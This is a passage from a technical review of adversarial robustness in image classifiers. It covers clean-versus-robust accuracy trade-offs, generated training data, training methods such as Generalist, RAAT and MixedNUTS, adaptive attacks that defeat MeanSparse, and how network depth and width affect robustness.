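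The WideResNet-94-16 was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026. The ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues, a larger version of the vision transformer in their TRADES sweep, is better by 2.1 points of clean accuracy and 1.3 points of robust accuracy. (The MeanSparse figure is doubtful, because attacks designed for this method have erased its gains on both CIFAR datasets.)

On CIFAR-10, the robust ViT-L/2 is almost as accurate as an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, and on CIFAR-100 it is 1.7 points more accurate. But the WideResNet dates from 2016, and the best ordinary models now reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 96.08% on CIFAR-100. To measure how much accuracy ViT-L/2 gives up for robustness, we'd need an ordinary ViT-L/2 trained for just as long on the same generated images.

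Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer with a billion parameters on about a billion images. The model reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports higher measured robustness on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training. It uses a network of coupled oscillators, units whose rotating states tend to synchronise with those of their neighbours. The network's clean accuracy is 86.81%, and it scores 76.63% under a version of AutoAttack for networks with random components. But images altered to fool a separate ResNet-50 reduced its accuracy to 70.59%. An attacker with full knowledge of the oscillator network should do at least as well as one who targets a different network, so 76.63% must be an overestimate.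 At 70.59%, the network is behind ViT-L/2 on both clean and robust accuracy. Its robustness is also sensitive to the design. Changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy to 92.06% but reduced robust accuracy to 0.03%.

### Sliding along the curve or moving it

A training method that gains clean accuracy by giving up robustness only moves the model along the existing trade-off curve. Changing the mixing weight ξ or the strength of the attacks used in training has this effect. For example, when Wang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, training with one attack step gave 75.0% clean accuracy and 50.6% accuracy under PGD, while three steps gave 73.0% and 52.5%.

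A training method moves the curve if it produces a combination of clean and robust accuracy that the old method can't produce at any setting. A better method can get closer to an architecture's true frontier but can't move it.

The best evidence that a new method has moved the accuracy-robustness curve is a sweep of the old method's settings in which every result falls below the new curve. Most papers compare against a single baseline model instead. If the new model is both more accurate and more robust than that baseline, either the curve has moved or the baseline was poorly tuned.

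### More training images

Networks learn to classify their training images robustly but not new ones, so more training images should help. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the extra images don't need human labels. They labeled the images with a normally trained network, then used them in adversarial training like any other examples.

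This works because a classifier can label clean images accurately without being robust. In Schmidt and colleagues' model with normally distributed inputs, the fragile classifier learned from a single labelled example can label all the others almost perfectly. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem of this kind, in which the gap between ordinary and robust generalisation closes with a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d, where d is the number of input values.

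Unlabelled data can also prevent the rise in clean error that Raghunathan and colleagues found when correctly labelled examples leave some weights undetermined. Among the models that fit the labelled and altered examples, their remedy, robust self-training, selects the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the ordinary model's.

In their three-weight example, ordinary training left the first two weights at 0, and the added example required them to sum to 1. Choosing the smallest weights that did so raised the clean error from 1 to 2.5. Unlabelled inputs reveal that the first two coordinates have mean squares of 1 and 9, so a change in the second weight alters predictions much more. Staying as close as possible to the old predictions means minimising

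$$w_1^2+9w_2^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad w_1+w_2=1$$

The solution is (0.9, 0.1, 1), with a clean error of only 0.1. In linear regression without noise, this procedure can never raise the clean error. It moves the model to the nearest weights that satisfy the new constraint, with distance measured by the difference in predictions. Because the true weights also satisfy that constraint, the move cannot take the model further from them.

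The gains on real images are large. Gowal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without additional photographs. According to RobustBench, these raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60.86% to 69.15% and robust accuracy from 30.03% to 36.88%. CIFAR-10 showed a similar gain, and later teams used the same architecture there with generated images:

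| Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real photographs (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated images (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million generated images (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million generated images (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The generated images in the last two rows come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures that resemble their training images. Gowal and colleagues introduced them to adversarial training in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). Wang, Pang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) and gained more than four points on both measures with half as many images, so generator quality probably matters more than the number of images. However, the training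 recipes also differ between papers, and only the first two rows are a controlled comparison.

RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data, since the generator can learn from the standard training set alone. The images still help because the network no longer sees the same 50,000 images hundreds of times, so it can't simply memorise them.

Wu and colleagues tested this by varying the share of generated images used to train a ViT-B/2 on CIFAR-10. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs, with up to 50 million generated images available.

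| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Raising the share of generated images in the training data from zero to 90% increased clean accuracy by 17 points and robust accuracy by almost 17. The architecture, the objective and the TRADES weight stayed the same, so the trade-off curve itself clearly moved. Clean accuracy gained most from the first 10%, while robust accuracy kept improving up to 90%. The network trained without real images did about as well as the best one.

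The gain is large partly because the starting point was weak. Vision transformers overfit badly on small datasets, and Wu and colleagues did not stop training early when robustness began to decline. The WideResNet-70-16 in the previous table started at 85.29% clean accuracy and gained 8 points, which is probably a better guide to the gain to expect from convolutional networks.

Web images with captions instead of class labels are another source of training data. Wang, Li and colleagues used a billion of them to train an image network, whose output for each image had to match that of a fixed text network given its caption. The attacker altered the image to make it match its caption less well. To classify an image, they compared the image network's output with the text network's outputs for the class names.

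### Changed objectives and schedules

Other researchers have kept the data fixed and changed what the network learns from each image. *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) argues that ordinary adversarial training pushes the decision boundary further from some images than the attack budget requires, which can put it in the wrong place for others. The method adds "helper" examples about twice as far from the original image as the attacked image is, and labels each with the class that an ordinary network gives to the attacked image. This trains the robust network to resist changes within the budget while allowing its prediction to change beyond it.

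*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of the same network separately, one on clean images and the other on attacked images. A third copy holds a running average of their parameters and becomes the final model. After 75 of the 120 epochs, the procedure starts copying the average back into the first two copies at regular intervals. Without this step, their parameters could diverge so much that the average would no longer make a good network. The final model is no larger than usual, and the extra clean training adds little computation because it involves no attack steps.

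*Robust Alignment*, from April 2026, focuses on training images near the decision boundary, which a network classifies correctly but an attacker can change to another class with only a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing the training attack on these images to that smaller budget improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness. Weakening the attack on all the other images reduced robustness sharply.

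The RAAT method therefore uses weaker attacks near the boundary. It also creates two randomly transformed versions of each image, attacks both, and blends the results. It penalises the network if its prediction for the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions for the two clean versions.

The following table compares these methods with baselines on the same architecture and dataset. Each pair of numbers gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

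| Method | Network and dataset | Baseline | With the method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helper-based training | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.53 / 56.66 | 86.86 / 57.09 |
| Helper-based training | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.33 / 60.73 | 88.16 / 60.97 |
| Helper-based training | PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.87 / 28.50 | 61.50 / 28.88 |
| Generalist | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 84.32 / 44.37 | 89.09 / 46.07 |
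| Generalist | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 60.10 / 23.87 | 62.97 / 23.96 |
| Generalist | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 64.02 / 34.96 | 65.48 / 35.88 |
| RAAT | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
| RAAT | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 87.54 / 51.76 |

Both measures improve in every row, though some of the gains are tiny. In the helper-based comparisons, both models use a million generated images, but the results come from different teams, so other training details may differ. The gain is mostly in clean accuracy and is larger for the small network than for the WideResNet.

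Without generated images, helper-based training seems to gain clean accuracy by giving up some robustness. *Robust Alignment* lists it at 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, while plain adversarial training reached 56.56% and 25.02% in the paper's own runs.

Generalist has the strongest evidence that the trade-off curve itself has moved, because it also tests a single network trained on a mix of the clean and adversarial losses. With equal weights (ξ = 0.5), a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 87.34% clean and 40.06% robust accuracy, a gain of 3.0 points in clean accuracy and a loss of 4.3 in robust accuracy compared with plain adversarial training. TRADES with a weight of 1 gave a similar result, at 87.88% and 40.32%. Generalist beats both by more than 1 point of clean accuracy and more than 5 points of robust accuracy.

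Part of this advantage may come from averaging parameters over time. *Robust Alignment* reports 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy for plain adversarial training with such averaging, on a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of the ResNet-18. Its robust accuracy is almost 4 points higher than Generalist's, but its clean accuracy is 5.6 points lower. A fair comparison would use the same averaging for every baseline.

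RAAT's gains are smaller. The best older method in the same experiments, which trains a network to make matching predictions on two attacked versions of an image, reached 83.42% clean accuracy and 47.72% robust accuracy on the ResNet-18. RAAT is ahead by 0.27 and 0.22 points, about the standard deviation between runs. A variant called RAAT++ reached 52.10% robust accuracy on the WideResNet-28-10 but only 82.80% clean accuracy. Compared with RAAT, it moves along the trade-off at a very poor rate, losing 4.7 points of clean accuracy to gain 0.3 points of robust accuracy. The paper's summary rows use the better variant for each measure separately, so no single network achieves all the improvements they list.

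Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger recent method, raised a PreActResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.09% to 82.76% and its robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. This is better evidence that RAAT helps, but both gains are less than one percentage point.

Averaging can also happen between epochs. In *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) blend the parameters after each epoch with those from the previous one, giving the older parameters more weight as training goes on, and continue training from the blend. This prevents abrupt changes in the decision boundary and reduces robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines late in training while accuracy on training images still rises. *Robust Alignment* reports 56.04% clean and 26.09% robust accuracy for this method with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.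 The method's robust accuracy is a point higher than that of plain adversarial training in the same paper, and its clean accuracy is half a point lower.

Changing the loss function still helps some networks that are already trained on generated images. RobustBench lists WideResNet-28-10 models from both *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2024) and the 2023 diffusion paper, each trained with 50 million generated images for CIFAR-100. The model with the new loss has 1.3 points higher clean accuracy and 0.4 points higher robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with 20 million generated images, the new loss raises robust accuracy by 0.4 points but lowers clean accuracy by 0.3 points. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports that another loss improves on TRADES by a larger margin, with gains of 2.5 points in clean accuracy and 1.1 points in robust accuracy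 for a WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-100.

Another way to protect clean accuracy is to leave most of a pretrained network's parameters unchanged. In their work on sparse fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues found that 5% of a vision transformer's parameters received 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Setting these parameters to zero in a robust network reduced its accuracy under PGD attack from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% reduced it only to 39.48%.

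Training only the high-gradient parameters gave a ViT-B higher robust accuracy than training all of them. It also beat LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of the original parameters, by 3.0 points of clean accuracy and 2.8 points of accuracy under PGD attack. The ViT-B result suggests that the method improves the trade-off itself, but on two other transformers it only came close to the robustness of full training.

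### Combining an accurate and a robust network

A defender can also run an ordinary and a robust network on the same image and combine their outputs. This differs from drawing one of them at random, which gives up far too much robustness when the ordinary network has none. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) averages the two networks' class probabilities:

$$p_{\text{mixed}}=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{accurate}}+\alpha\,p_{\text{robust}}$$

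When α is above ½, the robust network can override the accurate one if it is confident enough. Even if an attacker has made the accurate network completely certain of a wrong class, the mixture still gives the right answer when the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than (1 − α)/α, which is about 0.82 at α = 0.55.

The mixture should follow the accurate network on unaltered images that the robust one gets wrong. It therefore works best if the robust network is very confident when it is right, even under attack, and unsure when it is wrong. Robust networks already tend to behave this way, and MixedNUTS strengthens the tendency by transforming their raw class scores. It shifts the scores by a constant c, raises their magnitude to a power p and multiplies them by a factor s.

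Cubing the scores shows how this helps. Suppose there are two classes and one scores 0. The robust network scores the other at 2 when it is right about an attacked image, and at 0.5 when it is wrong about a clean one.

| | Score | Lead in probability | Score after cubing | Lead after cubing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, under attack | 2 | 0.76 | 8 | 0.999 |
| Wrong, without an attack | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.125 | 0.06 |

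At α = 0.55, the robust network's lead of 0.76 is too small to outweigh a fully fooled accurate network, but it becomes large enough after the transformation. On the clean image, the transformation reduces the lead that the accurate network needs to correct the robust network's mistake from 0.30 to 0.08.

Cubing preserves the order of the scores, so it does not change the robust network's own answers. According to the paper, the full transformation has a negligible effect on the accuracy of the separate networks. A search over candidate values selects s, p, c and α, and neither network needs further training.

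On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS, a mixture of models, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy. A single WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images has 75.22% and 42.66%, so the mixture gains 7.9 points of clean accuracy and loses less than a point of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS reaches 95.19% and 69.71%. The robust accuracies for MixedNUTS come from a version of AutoAttack adapted to the mixture, which was slightly stronger than the standard one.

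An earlier method from the same group used a third network to set the mixing weight for each image. It reached 85.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, but only 38.72% robust accuracy. Neither model is better on both measures, so the choice depends on how much robustness the user needs.

On CIFAR-100, the two networks in MixedNUTS together have 499.5 million parameters and need about 108 billion operations per image, compared with 39 billion for a WideResNet-70-16 alone. The accurate network was also pretrained on large outside datasets before training on CIFAR. MixedNUTS therefore achieves a better trade-off than its robust network alone, but it doesn't improve the trade-off curve of a fixed architecture.

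The ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues now has higher clean and robust accuracy than MixedNUTS on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy is 2.3 points higher and its clean accuracy only 0.6 points lower. It could presumably serve as the robust half of a pair, which might improve clean accuracy further.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse changes a robust network after training. Each channel in the network produces values that vary around an average. MeanSparse replaces every value within a set threshold of the average with the average itself and leaves the others unchanged. For example, if the average is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1, values of 0.45 and 0.55 both become 0.5, while 0.72 stays the same. The idea is that small deviations contribute little to clean accuracy, but an attacker can exploit them.

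MeanSparse hardly changes clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1 to 2 points. Bunzel accordingly lists MeanSparse models as the most robust on all four tests. But the output of the step it adds is constant near the average, so the gradient there is zero, which can cause gradient masking.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) invites outside researchers to submit attacks designed for particular models, so that new defences don't merely adapt to AutoAttack. The leaderboard now includes results from one such attack on MeanSparse. The attack runs the network normally but replaces MeanSparse's flat step with a smooth function when computing gradients.

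| Network and dataset | Original | MeanSparse under AutoAttack | MeanSparse under the adapted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the modified network is less robust than the original. MeanSparse therefore loses a little accuracy and a little robustness, rather than improving the trade-off or exchanging one for the other. The 62.12% for its ImageNet model comes from AutoAttack, so the true figure may well be lower.

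Another modification on the leaderboard had the same problem. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2021) took a robust WideResNet-70-16 and added a block intended to pull slightly different inputs towards the same internal state. The original network had a robust accuracy of 66.56%. The modified network reached 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell below the original, to 64.20%, once the test included adversarial images made for the original network. Adding those images to the test takes little effort.

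## Should a robust network be deeper or wider?

For the same amount of computation, deep and narrow convolutional networks are usually a little more robust after adversarial training than shallow and wide ones. Robustness also depends on where the extra layers and channels are placed, and several of the most robust designs have a small final stage. Both findings come mainly from experiments on standard training sets, and the gains seem to shrink with more data.

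Findings about depth and width often seem to contradict each other because some apply to ordinary training and others to adversarial training. An ordinarily trained image classifier has almost no robust accuracy at 8/255, whatever its depth or width, so theories of ordinary networks concern milder properties, such as how much a small perturbation changes the output. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity directly, so a large network that would be very sensitive after ordinary training can still be the better choice for adversarial training.

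### Networks trained in the ordinary way

elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, ran about 2,200 experiments on networks that detect intrusions from measurements of computer traffic. Without adversarial training, attacks succeeded more often as the number of hidden layers rose from one to five. Giving the network more input features generally helped the attacker too. The hidden layers also differed in width, from 64 to 512 units, so depth may not explain the whole trend. All the attacks followed gradients, so gradient masking could make some networks look safer than they are.

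Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied the question mathematically for fully connected ReLU networks. They measure how far the output moves, on average, when a random nearby point replaces the input. Their main theorem covers "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their random starting values. For a network with k layers of width m, d inputs and o outputs, and a common choice of starting weights called He initialisation, the movement per unit of perturbation is at most proportional to

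$$\sqrt{\frac{k^3m}{d}}\;e^{-m/k^3}+\sqrt{\frac od}$$

The first term rises until m reaches k³/2, which is about 63 units for 5 layers and 500 for 10, and then falls towards zero. Extra width therefore worsens the bound in narrow networks and improves it in wide ones. Extra depth worsens the bound, although the effect disappears in extremely wide networks.

LeCun initialisation starts from smaller weights, which multiplies the bound by (1/√2)^(k−2). Going from 5 to 10 layers in a very wide network then lowers the bound by a factor of almost 6. This is weaker evidence for depth than it seems, because these starting weights also multiply signals by about 1/√2 in each ReLU layer, making the outputs smaller. If the output and the change in it shrink together, the network's answer is no harder to change. The result is also an upper bound for random perturbations, so we can infer little from it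 about the worst perturbation after adversarial training.

### The first trade-off curves for depth and width

In 2019, Deng and colleagues used their five-point sweeps on CIFAR-10 to compare depth and width. Under ℓ2 attacks, they drew curves for VGG-16 with different numbers of filters and for VGG networks with 5, 16 and 19 layers. They also varied the width of a simpler convolutional network under ℓ∞ attacks.

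Larger networks were more accurate both with and without an attack. But they also had a steeper trade-off, because they lost more accuracy under attack when moving towards the accurate end of the curve. These seem to be the first curves of this kind.

The design doesn't separate the effect of a network's shape from the effect of its size. Deng and colleagues made the 5-layer network by cutting VGG-16 after its fourth convolutional layer and adding a fully connected layer. In the standard VGG-16, this cut removes every layer with 256 or 512 filters and about 98% of the convolutional weights, so the "shallow" network is also much narrower and smaller. Changing the number of filters also changes the parameter count and the amount of computation.

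The steeper trade-off could follow from higher accuracy, because a network that performs badly at both ends of its curve can lose little between them. Modest differences in slope are also weak evidence without repeat runs.

Deng and colleagues also found a more severe trade-off under ℓ∞ attacks than under ℓ2 attacks. However, changing all 3,072 values by the full ℓ∞ budget of 0.015 gives an ℓ2 length of 0.83, nearly three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.3, so the difference may come from the strength of the attack rather than the norm.

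### The law of robustness

A separate theory suggests that robust networks need many parameters. The Lipschitz constant K of a model is the most its output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance between inputs. A small K guarantees that small changes to the input have small effects on the output. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a lower bound on K for models that fit their training data very closely.

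Suppose there are n training points with d input values each, and the model has p parameters. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the part of the squared error that no model can avoid on new data. If the model's training error is at most σ² − κ for some positive κ, then with high probability

$$K\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Halving the lower limit on K takes four times as many parameters. Roughly n parameters are enough to fit the data, but a smooth fit with K of order 1 takes about nd.

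The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are random signs. In the high-dimensional data that the theorem covers, a function with a small K has nearly the same value almost everywhere. The chance that one such function fits all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/K²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. For at least one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/K², and rearranging this gives the law.

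The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the condition that smooth functions stay close to their average value. High-dimensional normal distributions satisfy it, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
- The output changes smoothly with the parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The labels contain some noise, and the model fits the training data better than the noise level allows on new data.

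For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d is 3,072, so nd is about 154 million. A WideResNet-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters and a WideResNet-70-16 has 267 million, so common networks fall on both sides of nd. The limit on K falls gradually as p grows, and the constant is unknown, so nd isn't a threshold. The relevant dimension is probably far smaller than the number of pixel values, since images vary in far fewer independent ways. If it were 30, nd would be 1.5 million.

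Bubeck and Sellke made similar estimates for two other datasets, and called them highly speculative. For MNIST, they put nd between 1 million and 10 million. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust networks of the time had. A vision transformer with a billion parameters has since reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, so good robustness doesn't require a network of that size.

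The law also concerns ℓ2 changes to the input, whereas most robustness tests on images use ℓ∞ attacks. It doesn't apply if training stops before the model fits the noise. Having enough parameters doesn't make a network robust either, since a huge network trained in the ordinary way is still fragile.

Later papers change some of the law's assumptions. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law from squared error to a broad family of losses. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general data distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a smooth fit. The factor d therefore depends on how the inputs are distributed, and we don't know the distribution of photographs.

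### From a smooth fit to robustness on new images

The law describes how a model fits its training data, while robust accuracy concerns new inputs. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for squared error and ℓ2 attacks. Suppose the average training error is T. An attack with budget ε can change the output by at most Kε, so the adversarial training loss is at most (√T + Kε)². On new data, the expected loss is at least σ². The adversarial loss on new data therefore exceeds the training value by at least

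$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt T+K\varepsilon\big)^2$$

For example, if σ = 0.2, T = 0.01 and Kε = 0.05, the adversarial training loss is at most 0.0225, but the loss on new data is at least 0.04. A smooth model that has fitted the noise therefore looks more robust on its training data than it is on new data.

More and colleagues then derive lower limits on K. Over the whole class of smooth functions, the limit grows like n^(1/d), as in earlier work that did not assume isoperimetry. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the limit barely grows with n. Even with an effective dimension of 30, n^(1/d) is only 1.43. If they consider only functions with a small adversarial loss, the limit also depends on the attack budget ε. With a fixed budget, the limit stops growing as n increases, levelling off at 0.1/ε in the example.

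Neither limit includes the number of parameters without an extra assumption such as isoperimetry. The work has no experiments and so far gives no guidance on the size or shape of a network.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) weakens one theoretical argument against large networks. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random signs, and a high value allows more overfitting. Attacks increase this complexity, and earlier bounds on the gap grew with both depth and width. Chu proves a bound that doesn't depend on either, and in a classification experiment the measured gap did not grow sharply with depth or width.

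### Wider networks need a stronger robustness term

*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) studies clean accuracy separately from stability, which is how often an attacker fails to change the network's answer. When the robustness term in the training objective had the same weight, like the one in TRADES, a wider network had higher clean accuracy, but attackers could change its answer on more images. Its robust accuracy could therefore be lower than a narrower network's.

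The same weight therefore puts a wider network closer to the accurate end of its trade-off curve. If two networks of different widths are trained with the same weight, they differ in their positions on their curves as well as in the curves themselves. Wu, Chen and colleagues increase the weight with width, which also avoids searching for a good value on a large network.

The TRADES sweep of ViT-B/2 showed that increasing the weight doesn't always help, so the weight has to be tuned for each network and dataset. Because the sweep covered only one width, it doesn't contradict the result on width.

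### Shrinking the last stage

A WideResNet has three stages. Each new stage doubles the number of channels and halves the height and width of the image representation. In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) varied the stages of a WideResNet-34-10 separately. The standard version has 5 blocks per stage and a width factor of 10 throughout.

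They first trained all 125 combinations of 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks per stage on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. The standard network ranked 45th in robust accuracy. Among networks with about 20 million parameters, robust accuracy differed by up to 6 points. The five most robust networks all had 1 or 3 blocks in the last stage. They then tried narrowing each stage instead of changing its depth. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD and compute relative to the standard network. The compute figures are estimates made for this report from the numbers of blocks and channels.

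| Blocks per stage | Width factors | Parameters | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-10 | 46.2M | 1.00 | 87.06% | 51.43% |
| 9-7-1 | 10-10-10 | 22.2M | 1.13 | 86.84% | 54.03% |
| 5-5-5 | 10-10-4 | 17.1M | 0.72 | 87.03% | 54.28% |
| 5-5-5 | 5-5-2 | 4.3M | 0.18 | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 5-5-5 | 20-20-8 | 68.1M | 2.88 | 88.12% | 55.35% |

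Narrowing the last stage from 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy by almost 3 points and left clean accuracy unchanged, with less computation and far fewer parameters. The paper also reports a second result for each network, 52.04% for the standard one and 54.99% for the 10-10-4 one. Chance therefore accounts for perhaps half a point or more of the gain, but not all of it.

The last stage can also be too small. Removing it left the network about 2 points less robust than the standard one. Reducing both the depth and width of the last stage did no better than reducing its width alone.

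Huang, Wang and colleagues explain the effect through the Lipschitz constant. They prove an upper bound on this constant for networks with random weights, and the bound grows with width and exponentially with depth. They also measured how strongly attacks changed the outputs of their trained networks. Shrinking the last stage made the whole network less sensitive, but narrowing the first stage reduced sensitivity only in that stage. They suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output. This is plausible, but shrinking the last stage may also reduce overfitting, since that stage normally contains about three-quarters of the network's parameters.

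### Equal parameters, unequal compute

Huang, Wang and colleagues scaled their design up to width factors of 20-20-8 and compared the resulting network, WRN-34-R, with an ordinary WideResNet-34-12 of equal size. Each pair of numbers gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, at the best point in training.

| Dataset and training | WideResNet-34-12 | WRN-34-R |
| --- | --- | --- |
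| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 87.20 / 49.18 | 87.85 / 50.03 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 84.59 / 51.83 | 86.02 / 53.46 |
| CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images | 90.36 / 60.96 | 90.56 / 61.56 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 56.47 / 24.85 | 56.75 / 25.23 |

The two networks have nearly the same number of parameters, but WRN-34-R needs twice the computation. A convolutional layer's parameters and operations both grow with the square of its width. When the three stages have the same width factor, their parameter counts are in the ratio 1:4:16, but each stage needs about the same number of operations because later stages work on smaller representations.

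$$\begin{aligned}\text{parameters: } & 20^2\cdot1+20^2\cdot4+8^2\cdot16=3024=12^2\cdot(1+4+16)\\ \text{operations: } & 20^2+20^2+8^2=864=2\cdot(3\cdot12^2)\end{aligned}$$

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) retrained WRN-34-R alongside WideResNet-46-14, which needs about as much computation. WRN-34-R had 85.80% clean and 53.23% robust accuracy, compared with 85.22% and 52.63% for WideResNet-46-14. WRN-34-R's lead is only 0.6 points on each measure, but it has about half as many parameters.

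### Depth against width at equal compute

Huang, Lu and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks, including 343 ways of distributing depth over the three stages and 512 ways of distributing width. Robustness had a rank correlation of 0.56 with depth, measured in blocks, but only 0.22 with width. In a random pair of these networks, the deeper one would be more robust about 78% of the time, and the wider one about 61%. The paper describes neither correlation as substantial, which seems too dismissive of depth. The networks also differ in compute, so the correlations don't show how best to divide a fixed amount of it between depth and width.

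To compare depth with width, the team fixed the number of operations and varied the balance between the two. Robustness was highest when the number of blocks, summed over all stages, made up about 70% of the combined total of blocks and width factors, and it fell quickly beyond that point. The share is 29% in a WideResNet-28-10 and 41% in a WideResNet-70-16. The team also recommends using about half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the others, and a small width factor there.

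Their RobustResNets combine this shape with a new type of block. The table compares them with ordinary WideResNets after TRADES training on CIFAR-10, with results averaged over three runs. Compute is in billions of operations per image.

| Network | Parameters | Compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5M | 5.2 | 84.62% | 51.66% |
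| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2M | 5.1 | 85.46% | 54.42% |
| WideResNet-46-14 | 128M | 18.6 | 85.22% | 52.63% |
| RobustResNet-A3 | 75.9M | 19.9 | 86.79% | 55.84% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267M | 38.8 | 85.51% | 52.80% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147M | 39.4 | 87.10% | 56.29% |

Much of this advantage comes from the block's design. The block reduces the number of channels before applying the larger filters, splits those filters into connected groups, and places the activation function before each convolution. It also includes a modified step that rescales the channels.

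In a WideResNet-70-16 with its ordinary proportions, the new block alone raised accuracy under a 40-step attack from 54.52% to 57.78%. Switching to the deep and narrow shape as well gave 57.9%, which is no real difference, but it halved the number of parameters and added half a point of clean accuracy. On ordinary blocks, the paper reports that the scaling rule adds about 2 points. The gains from the new block and the scaling rule therefore overlap, at least in the largest network.

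Two other studies reached similar designs. *RobArch* (2023) recommends making a network deeper and narrower within a fixed parameter budget until training becomes unstable. Its chosen network has four stages with 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks, so its last stage is also very short. The final steps toward a deeper, narrower network gain little. Of its two best networks, the deeper one was 0.10 points more robust under the two smaller attack budgets but 0.49 points less robust under the largest. The instability was catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse known from fast adversarial training, so a different training method might allow more depth.

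*Robust Principles* (2023) divides the number of channels in each stage by the number of blocks and averages the results. Lower ratios went with higher clean and robust accuracy, and the best networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. The paper gives 32 for ResNet-50, a common network with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. That figure matches an average over its first three stages:

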